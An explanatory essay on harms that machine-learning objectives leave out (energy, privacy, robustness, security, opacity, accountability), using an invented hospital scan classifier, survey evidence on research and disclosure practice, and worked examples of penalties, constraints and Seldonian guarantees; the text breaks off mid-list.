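# Harms of AI systems that learning-algorithm design tends to neglect

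## What does a learning algorithm optimise, and what does that leave out?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer gathers data and runs a learning algorithm on it, which adjusts a model's parameters to improve a score. The score usually measures how closely the model's outputs match known answers. The resulting model is a function that turns inputs into predictions, text or actions. Spam filters, medical classifiers and chatbots are all built with variations of this method.

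A good score leaves a lot unsettled. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, write that the design of such methods has so far put accuracy ahead of trustworthiness, and they go through the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI to see what each would change. Six costs, all of which touch those requirements, are easy to state:

- Energy: training and running a model uses electricity, and generating that electricity causes emissions.
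- Privacy loss: a model can reveal personal facts about the people whose records went into its training data.
- Poor robustness: performance drops when conditions differ from those in training.
- Weak security: someone can deliberately make the system fail.
- Opacity: people who need to know why a model produced an output cannot find out.
- Missing accountability: no identifiable party has to explain the system's conduct and bear the consequences of harm.

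### A classifier for five hospitals

Suppose a software company wants a model that detects a disease in medical scans. (Every number about this company is invented.) It collects 100,000 scans, 20,000 from each of five hospitals, whose doctors have marked each scan as diseased or healthy. One scan in ten shows the disease. The company plans to sell the model to these five hospitals first and then to others.

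*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, includes a real version of this set-up. Its Camelyon17 dataset contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether an image contains tumour.

### Training, step by step

Each example pairs a scan with the doctors' verdict on it. The company sets aside 20,000 pairs and trains on the remaining 80,000.

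The model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) uses the simple example of a straight line through a set of points, where the parameters are the slope and the intercept. A network that processes images can have millions of parameters. Whatever values its parameters have, the company's model takes in a scan and returns a probability of disease.

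A loss function turns each answer into a single number, lower for better. For yes-or-no questions a common choice is the logistic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a scan does show disease, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11, an output of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a confident mistake of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training looks for the parameters that make the average of these numbers as small as possible:

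$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, and $f_\theta$ is the model with those parameters. For the i-th scan $x_i$, the correct label is $y_i$, the model's output is $f_\theta(x_i)$, and ℓ is the loss on that output. The sum runs over all n = 80,000 training examples, and dividing by n gives the average loss. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this average the empirical risk, and the problem of minimising it empirical risk minimisation.

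Gradient descent is the usual way to solve it. *Learning Without Training* (2026) describes the method as starting with a guess at the parameters and repeatedly moving them a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For example, a model with one parameter, w, might predict w times x and be trained on two examples, x = 1 with answer 2 and x = 2 with answer 4. If the loss is the average squared error and the first guess is w = 1, the predictions are 1 and 2, the errors are 1 and 2, and the loss is 2.5. The gradient is −5, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1.5, and the loss falls to 0.625. Each further step halves the remaining distance to w = 2, where the loss is zero.

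Real training does this in many steps, using a few examples at a time. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) used 302,436 training images from Camelyon17 in batches of 32 and went through them ten times, which comes to about 94,500 adjustments. Each adjustment used electricity, which the formula doesn't include.

Accuracy does not appear in the formula either. The number of wrong answers stays flat while the parameters shift slightly, and then jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Minimising that number directly is computationally intractable in general, even for the simplest linear rules, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Designers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, and hope that accuracy improves too. Laufer and colleagues point out that designers sometimes choose a loss entirely for computational convenience.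 This matters because some of the six harms are much harder than others to write as a smooth function of θ, and nobody has such a function for whether an injured patient can find someone to sue, for example.

Language models follow the same pattern. The input is a stretch of text, and the correct label is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then usually tune the model further against ratings or checkable answers, which changes the score that training optimises but not the fact that it optimises a score.

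### The held-out test

A model that only stored all 80,000 scans with their labels would have a training loss of zero but would be useless on the next patient. The company wants a low expected loss on new scans, which it cannot compute because it does not have those scans. So it runs the model on the 20,000 scans it set aside and counts the correct answers. Suppose the model gets 94% right.

This is a good estimate of performance on new scans only if they come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the old ones. It also combines different kinds of error. At 94% accuracy, the model gets 1,200 test scans wrong. With 2,000 diseased patients in the test set, those errors could be 200 missed diseases and 1,000 false alarms, or 1,000 missed diseases and 200 false alarms, in which case the model misses half of the diseased patients. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012)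 notes that the accuracy needed depends on the task: 80% might be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more.

The test has nevertheless worked remarkably well for comparing algorithms. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the ranking of well-known image models on one dataset largely holds on others. The accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets, and a hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own patients.

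*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh et al., 2022) distinguishes learner-centric evaluation, which judges the learning algorithm, from application-centric evaluation, which predicts what will happen when a particular model is used in a particular setting. Accuracy on held-out data is suited to learner-centric evaluation but is often used as a substitute for application-centric evaluation.

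### Four ways to leave a cost out

The simplest way for a learning algorithm to neglect a harm is for its objective to have no term for it. Gradient descent changes parameters only in response to the loss. If two parameter settings give the same loss and one of them exposes patients' records, nothing in the procedure favours the other. Sometimes training pushes towards the harm, because memorising an unusual patient's scan lowers the loss on that scan. Designers have to choose to add a penalty or constraint that accounts for the harm.

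A harm can also be left out because the training data do not show it. The average covers scans from five hospitals, so a sixth hospital with different equipment has no effect on it. On Camelyon17, *WILDS* trained standard models on data from some of the hospitals and measured an average accuracy of 93.2% on new images from those hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital outside the training set. The drop is large, though the new hospital's images may have been harder to classify, since the two figures come from different test images. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 78.7% and 67.3% at two unfamiliar hospitals. Attackers' inputs are likewise absent from ordinary training data.

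Held-out scans from the same five hospitals have the same gaps as the training scans, so testing on them cannot reveal those gaps. Accuracy also measures only whether the model's answers are correct. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that an evaluation based only on a model's predictions leaves out whether anyone can interpret the model and how much energy it uses in operation, and that one based only on future consequences leaves out the energy already used in training.

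Finally, a system's harms may fall on people other than its designer. Economists call such effects externalities. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies the idea to optimisation, using the example of an office water cooler. A company assigns time slots to shorten the queue. Waiting times fall, but staff also have fewer of the chance conversations through which they worked together, which the objective did not include.

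*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula for this problem in the case of security breaches. If p is the chance of a breach, L is the firm's own loss, and e is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of L, the expected loss to everyone is (1 + e) × p × L. Suppose the classifier company faces a 2% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million and cost patients and hospitals another $1.5 million. The company should spend up to $20,000 a year to remove the risk if it counts only its own losses, and up to $50,000 if it also counts those of patients and hospitals.

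*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the same pattern in environmental damage and loss of privacy, though it acknowledges that a special tax on AI's environmental costs may count them twice if a general green tax already covers them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that nobody can make an actor bear an external cost without first tracing the harm to that actor. When accountability is missing, the other costs therefore tend to stay with whoever was harmed.

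| Cost | Does the objective have a term for it? | Do the training data show it? | Does the accuracy test measure it? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | No, but a meter does | No | The developer or operator pays the bill; others bear the emissions |
| Privacy loss | No | They hold the records, not the harm of exposing them | No | Mostly the people in the data |
| Poor robustness | Only for conditions in the training set | No | Not if test and training data share a source | Users and patients; the developer too, if customers leave |
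| Weak security | No | Not unless someone adds attacks | No | The firm in part, its customers and partners in part |
| Opacity | No | No: labels give the diagnosis, not the reason | No | People who need to check or contest a result |
| Missing accountability | No | No | No | Whoever suffers the harm |

The "no" entries call for different repairs. The company could read its electricity meter tomorrow and limit its use, but reweighting the loss would not give it scans from a sixth hospital.

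### Two models with one score

In this example, the company has two candidate models, and the figures are again invented. Model A is a large neural network. Model B is a short scoring rule that adds up eight measurements from the scan. (A model this small might well not be accurate enough on real scans.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out scans | 94% | 94% |
| Electricity for training | 900 kWh | 15 kWh |
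| How often an outsider correctly guesses whether a scan was in the training data (chance is 50%) | 68% | 53% |
| Accuracy at a sixth hospital | 74% | 86% |
| Accuracy after small deliberate changes to the scans | 45% | 20% |
| What a doctor can learn about a result | The probability only | The eight measurements and their weights |
| Who answers for errors | Nobody: the contract disclaims liability and no logs exist | The company, by contract, with a log of each output |

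The test gives no reason to prefer either model. Model B looks better on most rows but is much easier to attack. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, where single simple models tend to leak little about their training data but break easily under attack. The "Rashomon set" is the set of all models whose objective comes within a small tolerance of the best one, typically with a loss of 1–3% in accuracy. Ordinary development produces many such models, because each new random seed or change of settings can yield another, so the company chooses among them whether it means to or not. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) uses "multiplicity" for differences between these models that matter in the world.

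Models that score equally under familiar conditions do not always differ much under changed ones. *WILDS* compared repeated training runs on most of its datasets and found that accuracy varied only slightly more under changed conditions (a standard deviation of 2.6 points on average) than under familiar ones (2.0 points). *WILDS* suggests that training on several sources at once, and choosing models with data from a further source, may have narrowed the spread. A company that did neither would have less reason to expect so small a spread.

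### Algorithm, model and system

The last row of that table does not describe the models, because the company could swap the two contracts without changing any parameters. People who discuss harm from "the algorithm" often conflate the learning algorithm, the trained model, and the surrounding system of software, staff and rules through which the model affects people.

The company runs the learning algorithm perhaps a handful of times. The algorithm determines how much electricity training uses and how much the parameters depend on any one patient's scan. Hospitals run the trained model, a file of numbers, every day. Running it is called inference. The model's size largely determines how much electricity it uses per scan. Its parameters determine how it responds to an unfamiliar scanner or a doctored image, and how hard it is for a person to understand.

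The learning algorithm does not determine the rest of the system, including who may send queries, whether a radiologist takes a second look, which logs are kept, who signed the contract and where the alarm threshold is set. With the same model, a hospital that flags every scan that scores above 0.2 instead of 0.5 will catch more disease but also send more healthy people for further tests. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) also lists harms that need no technical fault, such as harm caused when a driver leaves the seat of a semi-autonomous car.

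A privacy harm can involve every level. The learning algorithm determines how much information from a patient's scan ends up in the parameters, each hospital that installs the model file receives that information, and the system's access rules determine whether an outsider can send enough queries to extract it.

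## What is the evidence that these costs are neglected?

An objective with no term for energy or privacy does not prove that anyone neglects them. The company that sells scan classifiers, for example, could train on accuracy alone and still refuse to ship a model that leaks patient records. To find out what usually happens, researchers have counted what authors aim for in their papers, what they write about harm, and what companies publish about their models. This evidence is mostly about what people write, with much less on what developers do without writing it down.

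### Early complaints and a small survey

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, complained that reports of progress in AI plot performance over time but omit the data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, hardware, computing cycles and development time needed to achieve it. They also named harms to outsiders, including environmental damage, lost privacy, opaque decisions, and the skills people lose by relying on a system.

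One of the paper's examples compares systems from 22 papers on recognising handwritten digits. It plots each system's error rate against its power consumption. Most systems were off the Pareto frontier, meaning that for each of these, another system did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A chart of error rates alone would not show this. But the paper argues from examples and does not count how often researchers leave costs out.

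*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) examined a small sample of 60 papers from the leading conferences ACL (language), NeurIPS (machine learning in general) and CVPR (computer vision). It classified each paper by whether it presented better accuracy, better efficiency, both or something else as its main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result.

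If each conference supplied about 20 papers, a single paper shifts its conference's share by five percentage points, and the true figure for CVPR could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The NeurIPS figure also needs qualifying because, according to a footnote, 55% of those papers proved something about how fast performance improves with more examples or more steps, which is a kind of efficiency.

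### One hundred highly cited papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) is the most detailed study. It covers the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property presented as desirable, which they called a value.

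Performance appeared most often, in 96% of the papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). The team had started with a list of ethical principles and user rights to look for, but no paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

The team also recorded how each of the 100 papers justified its research. Sixty-eight mentioned no need in society, 17 named one without explaining how the research related to it, 11 explained the connection somewhat, and 4 explained it rigorously. Ninety-eight did not mention possible negative impacts, one mentioned them, and one discussed them.

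Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers, which gives some indication of how reliable these numbers are. Their agreement on which values a paper expressed was only moderate (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so another team might well get 80% or 90% for efficiency. They agreed more closely about societal need and negative impacts, and different annotators would be unlikely to overturn a result of 98 to 2.

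The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. Birhane and colleagues deliberately picked influential papers, because newcomers learn from them what the field rewards, and left the question of whether the pattern holds elsewhere to later work. A paper may attract citations because its method beats the previous best, in which case the sample would overstate the field's interest in performance.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) applied keyword-based classifiers to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, covering 32 subfields. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, while those in computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. The emphasis on performance therefore extends beyond 100 famous papers and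 beyond machine learning. The study provides much less evidence about whether papers fail to mention harms, because abstracts have little room to discuss them and keywords miss values that authors express indirectly.

The 84% for efficiency is compatible with the low shares in *Green AI*, and with the claim that researchers ignore energy, because it measures something broader. Schwartz and colleagues looked for a paper's main contribution, while Birhane and colleagues counted any sentence that praised efficiency, including speed, low cost, memory use and needing fewer labels as well as energy. A paper that praises a method for halving training time therefore counts even if nobody measured the energy used. Schwartz and colleagues add that work on efficient models generally had motives other than the environment, such as fitting a model onto a phone or making a car react in time. Researchers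 evidently care about how much time, money and memory they or their users need for computing, but the 84% does not show whether they also care about emissions.

### What authors wrote when a conference asked

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90% had a real statement. The rest effectively opted out, often by writing that the requirement was not applicable.

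The two sets of papers are not comparable, since one is a selection of highly cited work and the other is a whole conference. But the jump from almost no discussion of consequences to 90% suggests that the 98% figure partly reflects authors not having been asked about them.

Most researchers wrote little when asked for broader impact statements. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on theirs. The statements also leaned positive. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative", though they call this a crude proxy. A few researchers took the task seriously. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on the language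 model GPT-3, was 4,337 words long and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and sorted the consequences by theme:

- Bias and fairness: 24%
- Robustness and reliability: 21%
- Privacy: 19%
- Interpretability: 10%
- The environment: 10%

These shares include benefits as well as harms. An author who wrote that a method would save energy counts under the environment, so the share who said their work might damage the environment is at most 10%, and probably well below that. The study does not report accountability as a type of impact.

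NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist question after one year. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces a recent version of the checklist, in which authors state whether their paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts. They can answer "N/A" if they believe their work has no societal impact, but should explain why. The checklist's examples of negative impacts include disinformation, surveillance, unfairness, privacy and security, but not energy use.

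### What companies publish about their models

Companies now build most of the best-known models, so their release documents may matter more than conference papers. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, compares what developers reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. It lists nine benchmarks for capabilities such as mathematics and programming, and nine for responsible AI, which test for problems such as bias, misuse and false statements. Out of 63 possible results of each kind, developers had reported 36 for capability and 5 for responsible AI. Three of the five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

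AI laboratories seldom report results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. Stanford HAI cautions that this does not mean they ignore such problems, since they test models internally and try to make them fail before release. Even a full set of results would omit some costs, because none of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks measures electricity use or whether a person can understand an output.

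*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many uses. It scores each developer on its disclosure of 100 items of information, from the sources of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

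The scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable, because the team had rewritten the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and gathered information itself for six companies instead of relying on their own reports. Some of the decline is probably real, though. Six companies with scores in both years all scored lower, by amounts ranging from 2 points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral, and some stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its model's training energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. On the index's nine items about computing, which include energy, carbon and water, IBM and Writer disclosed everything, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Midjourney and Mistral disclosed nothing.

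Other counts of environmental disclosure also come out low:

- Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, examined 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025. Direct disclosure of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and then dropped sharply. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, 84% of usage in May 2025 went through models whose developers had released nothing from which to estimate their impact.
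- *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found environmental information for less than 0.2% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Many of those are presumably experiments or modified copies of other models, so the figure probably makes serious developers look worse than they are.

Some companies do publish emissions data. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), Meta publishes training emissions for each release of its Llama models, and Google publishes energy and emissions per prompt for its Gemini apps but not for training. Microsoft offers its cloud customers an emissions dashboard, but it has no separate figures for AI.

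*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. They can study these by querying a model, but they cannot measure a company's electricity use or find out where it got its data.

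### Specialists and products

Hundreds of machine learning papers a year study some of these harms, but the typical paper can still neglect them. Stanford HAI counted 1,521 papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences in 2025, up from 329 in 2019. Of these, 641 were on security and safety and 248 were on privacy and data governance. Responsible AI papers made up only about 8% of papers at the four general conferences, a share that has barely changed since 2019. The count has no category for energy.

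Silence in a paper or a release report also does not show neglect in a product. A survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey gives some idea of what organisations do about AI risks. These are the shares of respondents in 2025:

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
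| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% |

Security hardly looks neglected in the survey, and privacy is somewhere in the middle. The survey has no respondents from China, and people may exaggerate their own precautions, but exaggeration would not easily explain why the answers differ so much between risks. The claim of neglect is strongest for environmental impact, where papers, release reports and managers' answers all support it, and it has reasonable support for opacity. For security, the evidence better supports the narrower claim that developers rarely publish comparable results.

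### Why it happens

Schwartz and colleagues blame this neglect on leaderboards, public rankings that typically list accuracy but not the resources used. This is plausible because a researcher who halves a model's energy use does not move up such a ranking. Stanford HAI likewise notes that the best-known public evaluators concentrate on reasoning, programming and mathematics. But none of these studies compared similar groups of researchers with and without a leaderboard, so they show only that the rankings and the neglect occur together.

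The evidence on publication incentives is closer to an experiment. When NeurIPS changed its rules and asked authors to write about the consequences of their work, most did. The conference set no standard of quality for these statements, and most were a short paragraph. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the process in many ways encouraged minimal engagement. This is good evidence that publication rules affect what authors write, but not that they affect which algorithms authors design.

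Corporate influence is another possible explanation. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of papers in their sample with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008/09 to 55% in 2018/19. If working for a company made people reluctant to discuss harm, we would expect purely industrial papers to have opted out of the 2020 statements more often than purely academic ones. They opted out less often, at 7% against 11%. This doesn't support the simple version of the theory, but the difference is small, only eight industrial papers opted out, and a company's authors could write a statement that avoids anything awkward.

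Some harms are also hard to measure. Stanford HAI points out that a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic, so no single score works everywhere. This difficulty may well explain some of the missing benchmark results, but not the missing energy figures from companies that used to publish them.

The remaining explanation is that developers neglect costs that fall on other people, and it has the most direct support. Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers, who described giving disclosure low priority unless it helped to sell the product or satisfied a legal requirement. The business survey fits this too: respondents were most likely to act on wrong answers and break-ins, which hurt their own firms, and far less likely to act on environmental damage. (Many of them presumably rent models from someone else and have little control over the electricity.)

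If this explanation is right, developers should disclose more when customers or regulators want them to. Wan and colleagues found that the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, and that companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that had not. Neither comparison is conclusive. For example, companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

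## How can a harm be written into a learning problem?

Customers and regulators can only enforce a demand that they can check. "Do not harm patients" gives the company that sells scan classifiers nothing to measure, and nobody could later show that it had failed. To turn the demand into a design requirement, someone has to decide whose harm counts, how to measure it, where the limit lies, how to test for it, and what happens if the system fails. Two of the company's requirements might look like this (the limits are invented):

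| Decision | Missed disease | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | Patients whose disease the model misses | People affected by the emissions |
| Measure | Share of diseased scans that the model calls healthy | Kilowatt-hours used in training |
| Limit | 5% | 500 kWh |
| Test | An upper bound on that share, at 95% confidence, from scans not used in training | A meter reading |
| On failure | Hospitals keep their present procedure | The company does not release the model |

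Only one of the company's two candidates, the short scoring rule, meets the electricity requirement. It took 15 kWh to train, while the large neural network took 900 kWh.

### Deciding what to require

Requirements engineering means working out what a software system must do and for whom. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists about how this work changes when developers train software instead of coding it by hand. One said that customers do not understand the performance measures. Another pointed out that if 10% of records contain errors, a classifier that never reports an error is 90% accurate. The same would be true of a model that called all of the company's scans healthy. Somebody has to notice this problem before a measure goes into the contract.

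Vogelsang and Borg also want the specification to list the personal characteristics that a model must not use and the decisions that users will need explained. Developers can check performance on the training data right after training, but they have to wait until the system is running to see how it performs in use, so testing has to continue for as long as people rely on it.

Real projects can leave much of this undecided. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied 15 months of a Brazilian government project that sorts citizens' proposals by theme. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from the project's files. The team had formally recorded only 38 of these (40%), which included none of the 17 criteria for the project's success. One participant expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that the team had never defined one. In six interviews,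 nobody substantively discussed whether the classifier worked worse for some groups of citizens. This is a single project, and the lead researcher worked on it, so the 40% figure may not hold elsewhere.

The Brazilian study also suggests that people cannot always make these decisions in advance. Some participants found out what they wanted only when they saw the model's output. This is a reasonable way to discover a requirement, but a team that sets its limit after seeing the results needs new data for the test.

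A requirement also rests on assumptions about the world. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a standard formula for this, D, S ⊨ R: if the assumptions D hold, a system built to specification S meets requirement R. They tested a simulated car that had to brake for pedestrians and found that it consistently failed to detect children. They then compared several repairs:

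- A larger detection network was more accurate but took 28% longer per image, so the car still braked too late at short distances.
- Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Training on 50 examples of failures barely helped.
- Making the car brake gently when it was only 30% confident of a pedestrian cut collisions with children from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs), with no retraining.
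- Rewriting the requirement made its limits on visibility explicit.

The runs were few and simulated, but they show that a requirement on the whole system allows repairs that take less work than retraining. The last repair, excluding thick fog from the requirement, needs scrutiny because a developer can use it to pass the test without making anyone in thick fog safer.

Methods for doing this are still immature. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes a lack of validated techniques for "non-functional" requirements, which concern qualities such as fairness or security rather than the system's basic task.

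### Fairness as a precedent

Cheng, Varshney and Liu point out in *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) that technical work on responsible AI has mostly been about fairness. Researchers have therefore had the most practice at expressing complaints about unfairness mathematically. In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth argue that people who want algorithms to respect aims such as fairness and privacy should define those aims precisely enough to build them into the design, and then decide how much accuracy to give up for them.

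*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives an artificial example of why good intentions and good data may not be enough. An employer predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumé scores. The applicants come from two equally large groups, A with an average aptitude of 1 and B with an average of −1, and aptitude has a variance of 1 within each group. Each résumé score is the applicant's true aptitude plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1.

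The straight line with the smallest average squared error multiplies the résumé score by two-thirds to get its prediction. Group A's average prediction is therefore 0.67 when its true average is 1, and group B's is −0.67 when its true average is −1. The line underrates A by 0.33 and overrates B by 0.33, a gap of 0.67 between the groups. The gap comes from the objective, because pulling every prediction towards the overall average reduces the squared error when scores are noisy. It arises even though the records are unbiased, neither group is a minority, and the line never uses an applicant's group, and more data would not remove it.

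### Penalties

The simplest remedy is to add the harm to the loss. If L(θ) is the average loss and g(θ) is the measured harm, training solves

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda\, g(\theta)$$

where the designer picks the weight λ. In the résumé example, the model is a line with slope w, the loss works out as 3w² − 4w + 2, and the gap is 2(1 − w) for slopes up to 1. A weight of 0.85 moves the best slope from 0.67 to 0.95. The gap falls to 0.1, and the loss rises from 0.67 to 0.91.

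A penalty sets only the rate at which training trades harm against loss, so it does not guarantee any particular level of harm. A designer who wants a gap of 0.1 would have to know a lot about the applicants to work out that the right weight is 0.85. If the noise in the résumé scores had half the variance, the right weight would be 0.375.

In practice, designers find the weight by trial and error. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a search that took seven complete training runs to find a network with half of its parameters set to zero. They also worry about accountability, because a developer can weaken a safety requirement by lowering its weight and call the change routine tuning.

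### Constraints and their price

A constraint states the limit itself:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable harm, in the same units as the harm. One common way to solve the problem is to let the weight adjust during training:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(g(\theta)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The weight λ is now called a Lagrange multiplier. It usually starts at zero and never goes below it. After each training step, the algorithm raises λ if the harm is above the limit and lowers it if the harm is under the limit.

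With a limit of 0.1 in the résumé example, λ settles at 0.85, the same value as before, without anyone having to guess it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the multiplier a shadow price, the rate at which the best result would improve as the limit is relaxed. Tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.09 would therefore raise the loss by about 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0085. If the multiplier is zero, a slightly tighter limit would not raise the loss.

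The résumé example is convex, which roughly means that its trade-off curve has no dents, so each point on the curve can be reached with some fixed weight. This is rarely guaranteed for neural networks. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong, in which the goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. No fixed weight λ gives this answer, because minimising cos x + λ sin x always gives one of the two ends of the range. If λ is below 1, the result is x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and if λ is above 1, it is x = 0, which is needlessly strict. An adjustable multiplier does find the answer, but only after the team damped the updates to stop them from oscillating.

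They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The closest one that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target, at 84% accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the penalty method, since the team acknowledges that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. Each run with a multiplier took about 5% longer.

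Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for preferences that have no natural threshold. Constraints also have weaknesses. The model may meet the limit on the training data but break it on new data. This kind of training also needs a smooth measure of harm. The number of missed diseases isn't smooth, so the company would have to train on a substitute, as it does for accuracy, and check the actual number afterwards.

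### Searching for the Pareto frontier

If nobody has agreed on a limit, a developer can solve the constrained problem for many limits and show people the results. In symbols, a model θ is on the Pareto frontier if no other model θ′ has

$$L(\theta')\le L(\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad g(\theta')\le g(\theta)$$

with at least one of the two strictly smaller. For the résumé example, the frontier is L = 1 − g + 0.75g², for gaps between 0 and 0.67:

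| Gap between groups | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

Reducing the gap from 0.67 to 0.40 raises the loss by only 0.05, while removing the last 0.20 raises it by 0.17. An employer could reasonably want to know this before choosing a limit. But Thomas and colleagues point out that the frontier does not determine which limit to choose. For a neural network, a developer can only estimate the frontier, which takes many training runs.

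### A guarantee on the training procedure

The training data are a random sample, and a different sample would have produced a different model. Thomas and colleagues therefore place the requirement on the learning algorithm, a, which takes a dataset D and returns a model a(D):

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

If δ is 0.05, at most 5% of the datasets that the developer might have drawn would lead the algorithm to return a model that breaks the limit. Algorithms that meet such a condition are called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user chooses the definition of harm, the limit and δ, and the algorithm's designer has to make the guarantee hold. Differentially private training also comes with a guarantee on the procedure, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result.

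Their regression algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts, with 20% for choosing a model and 80% for testing it.
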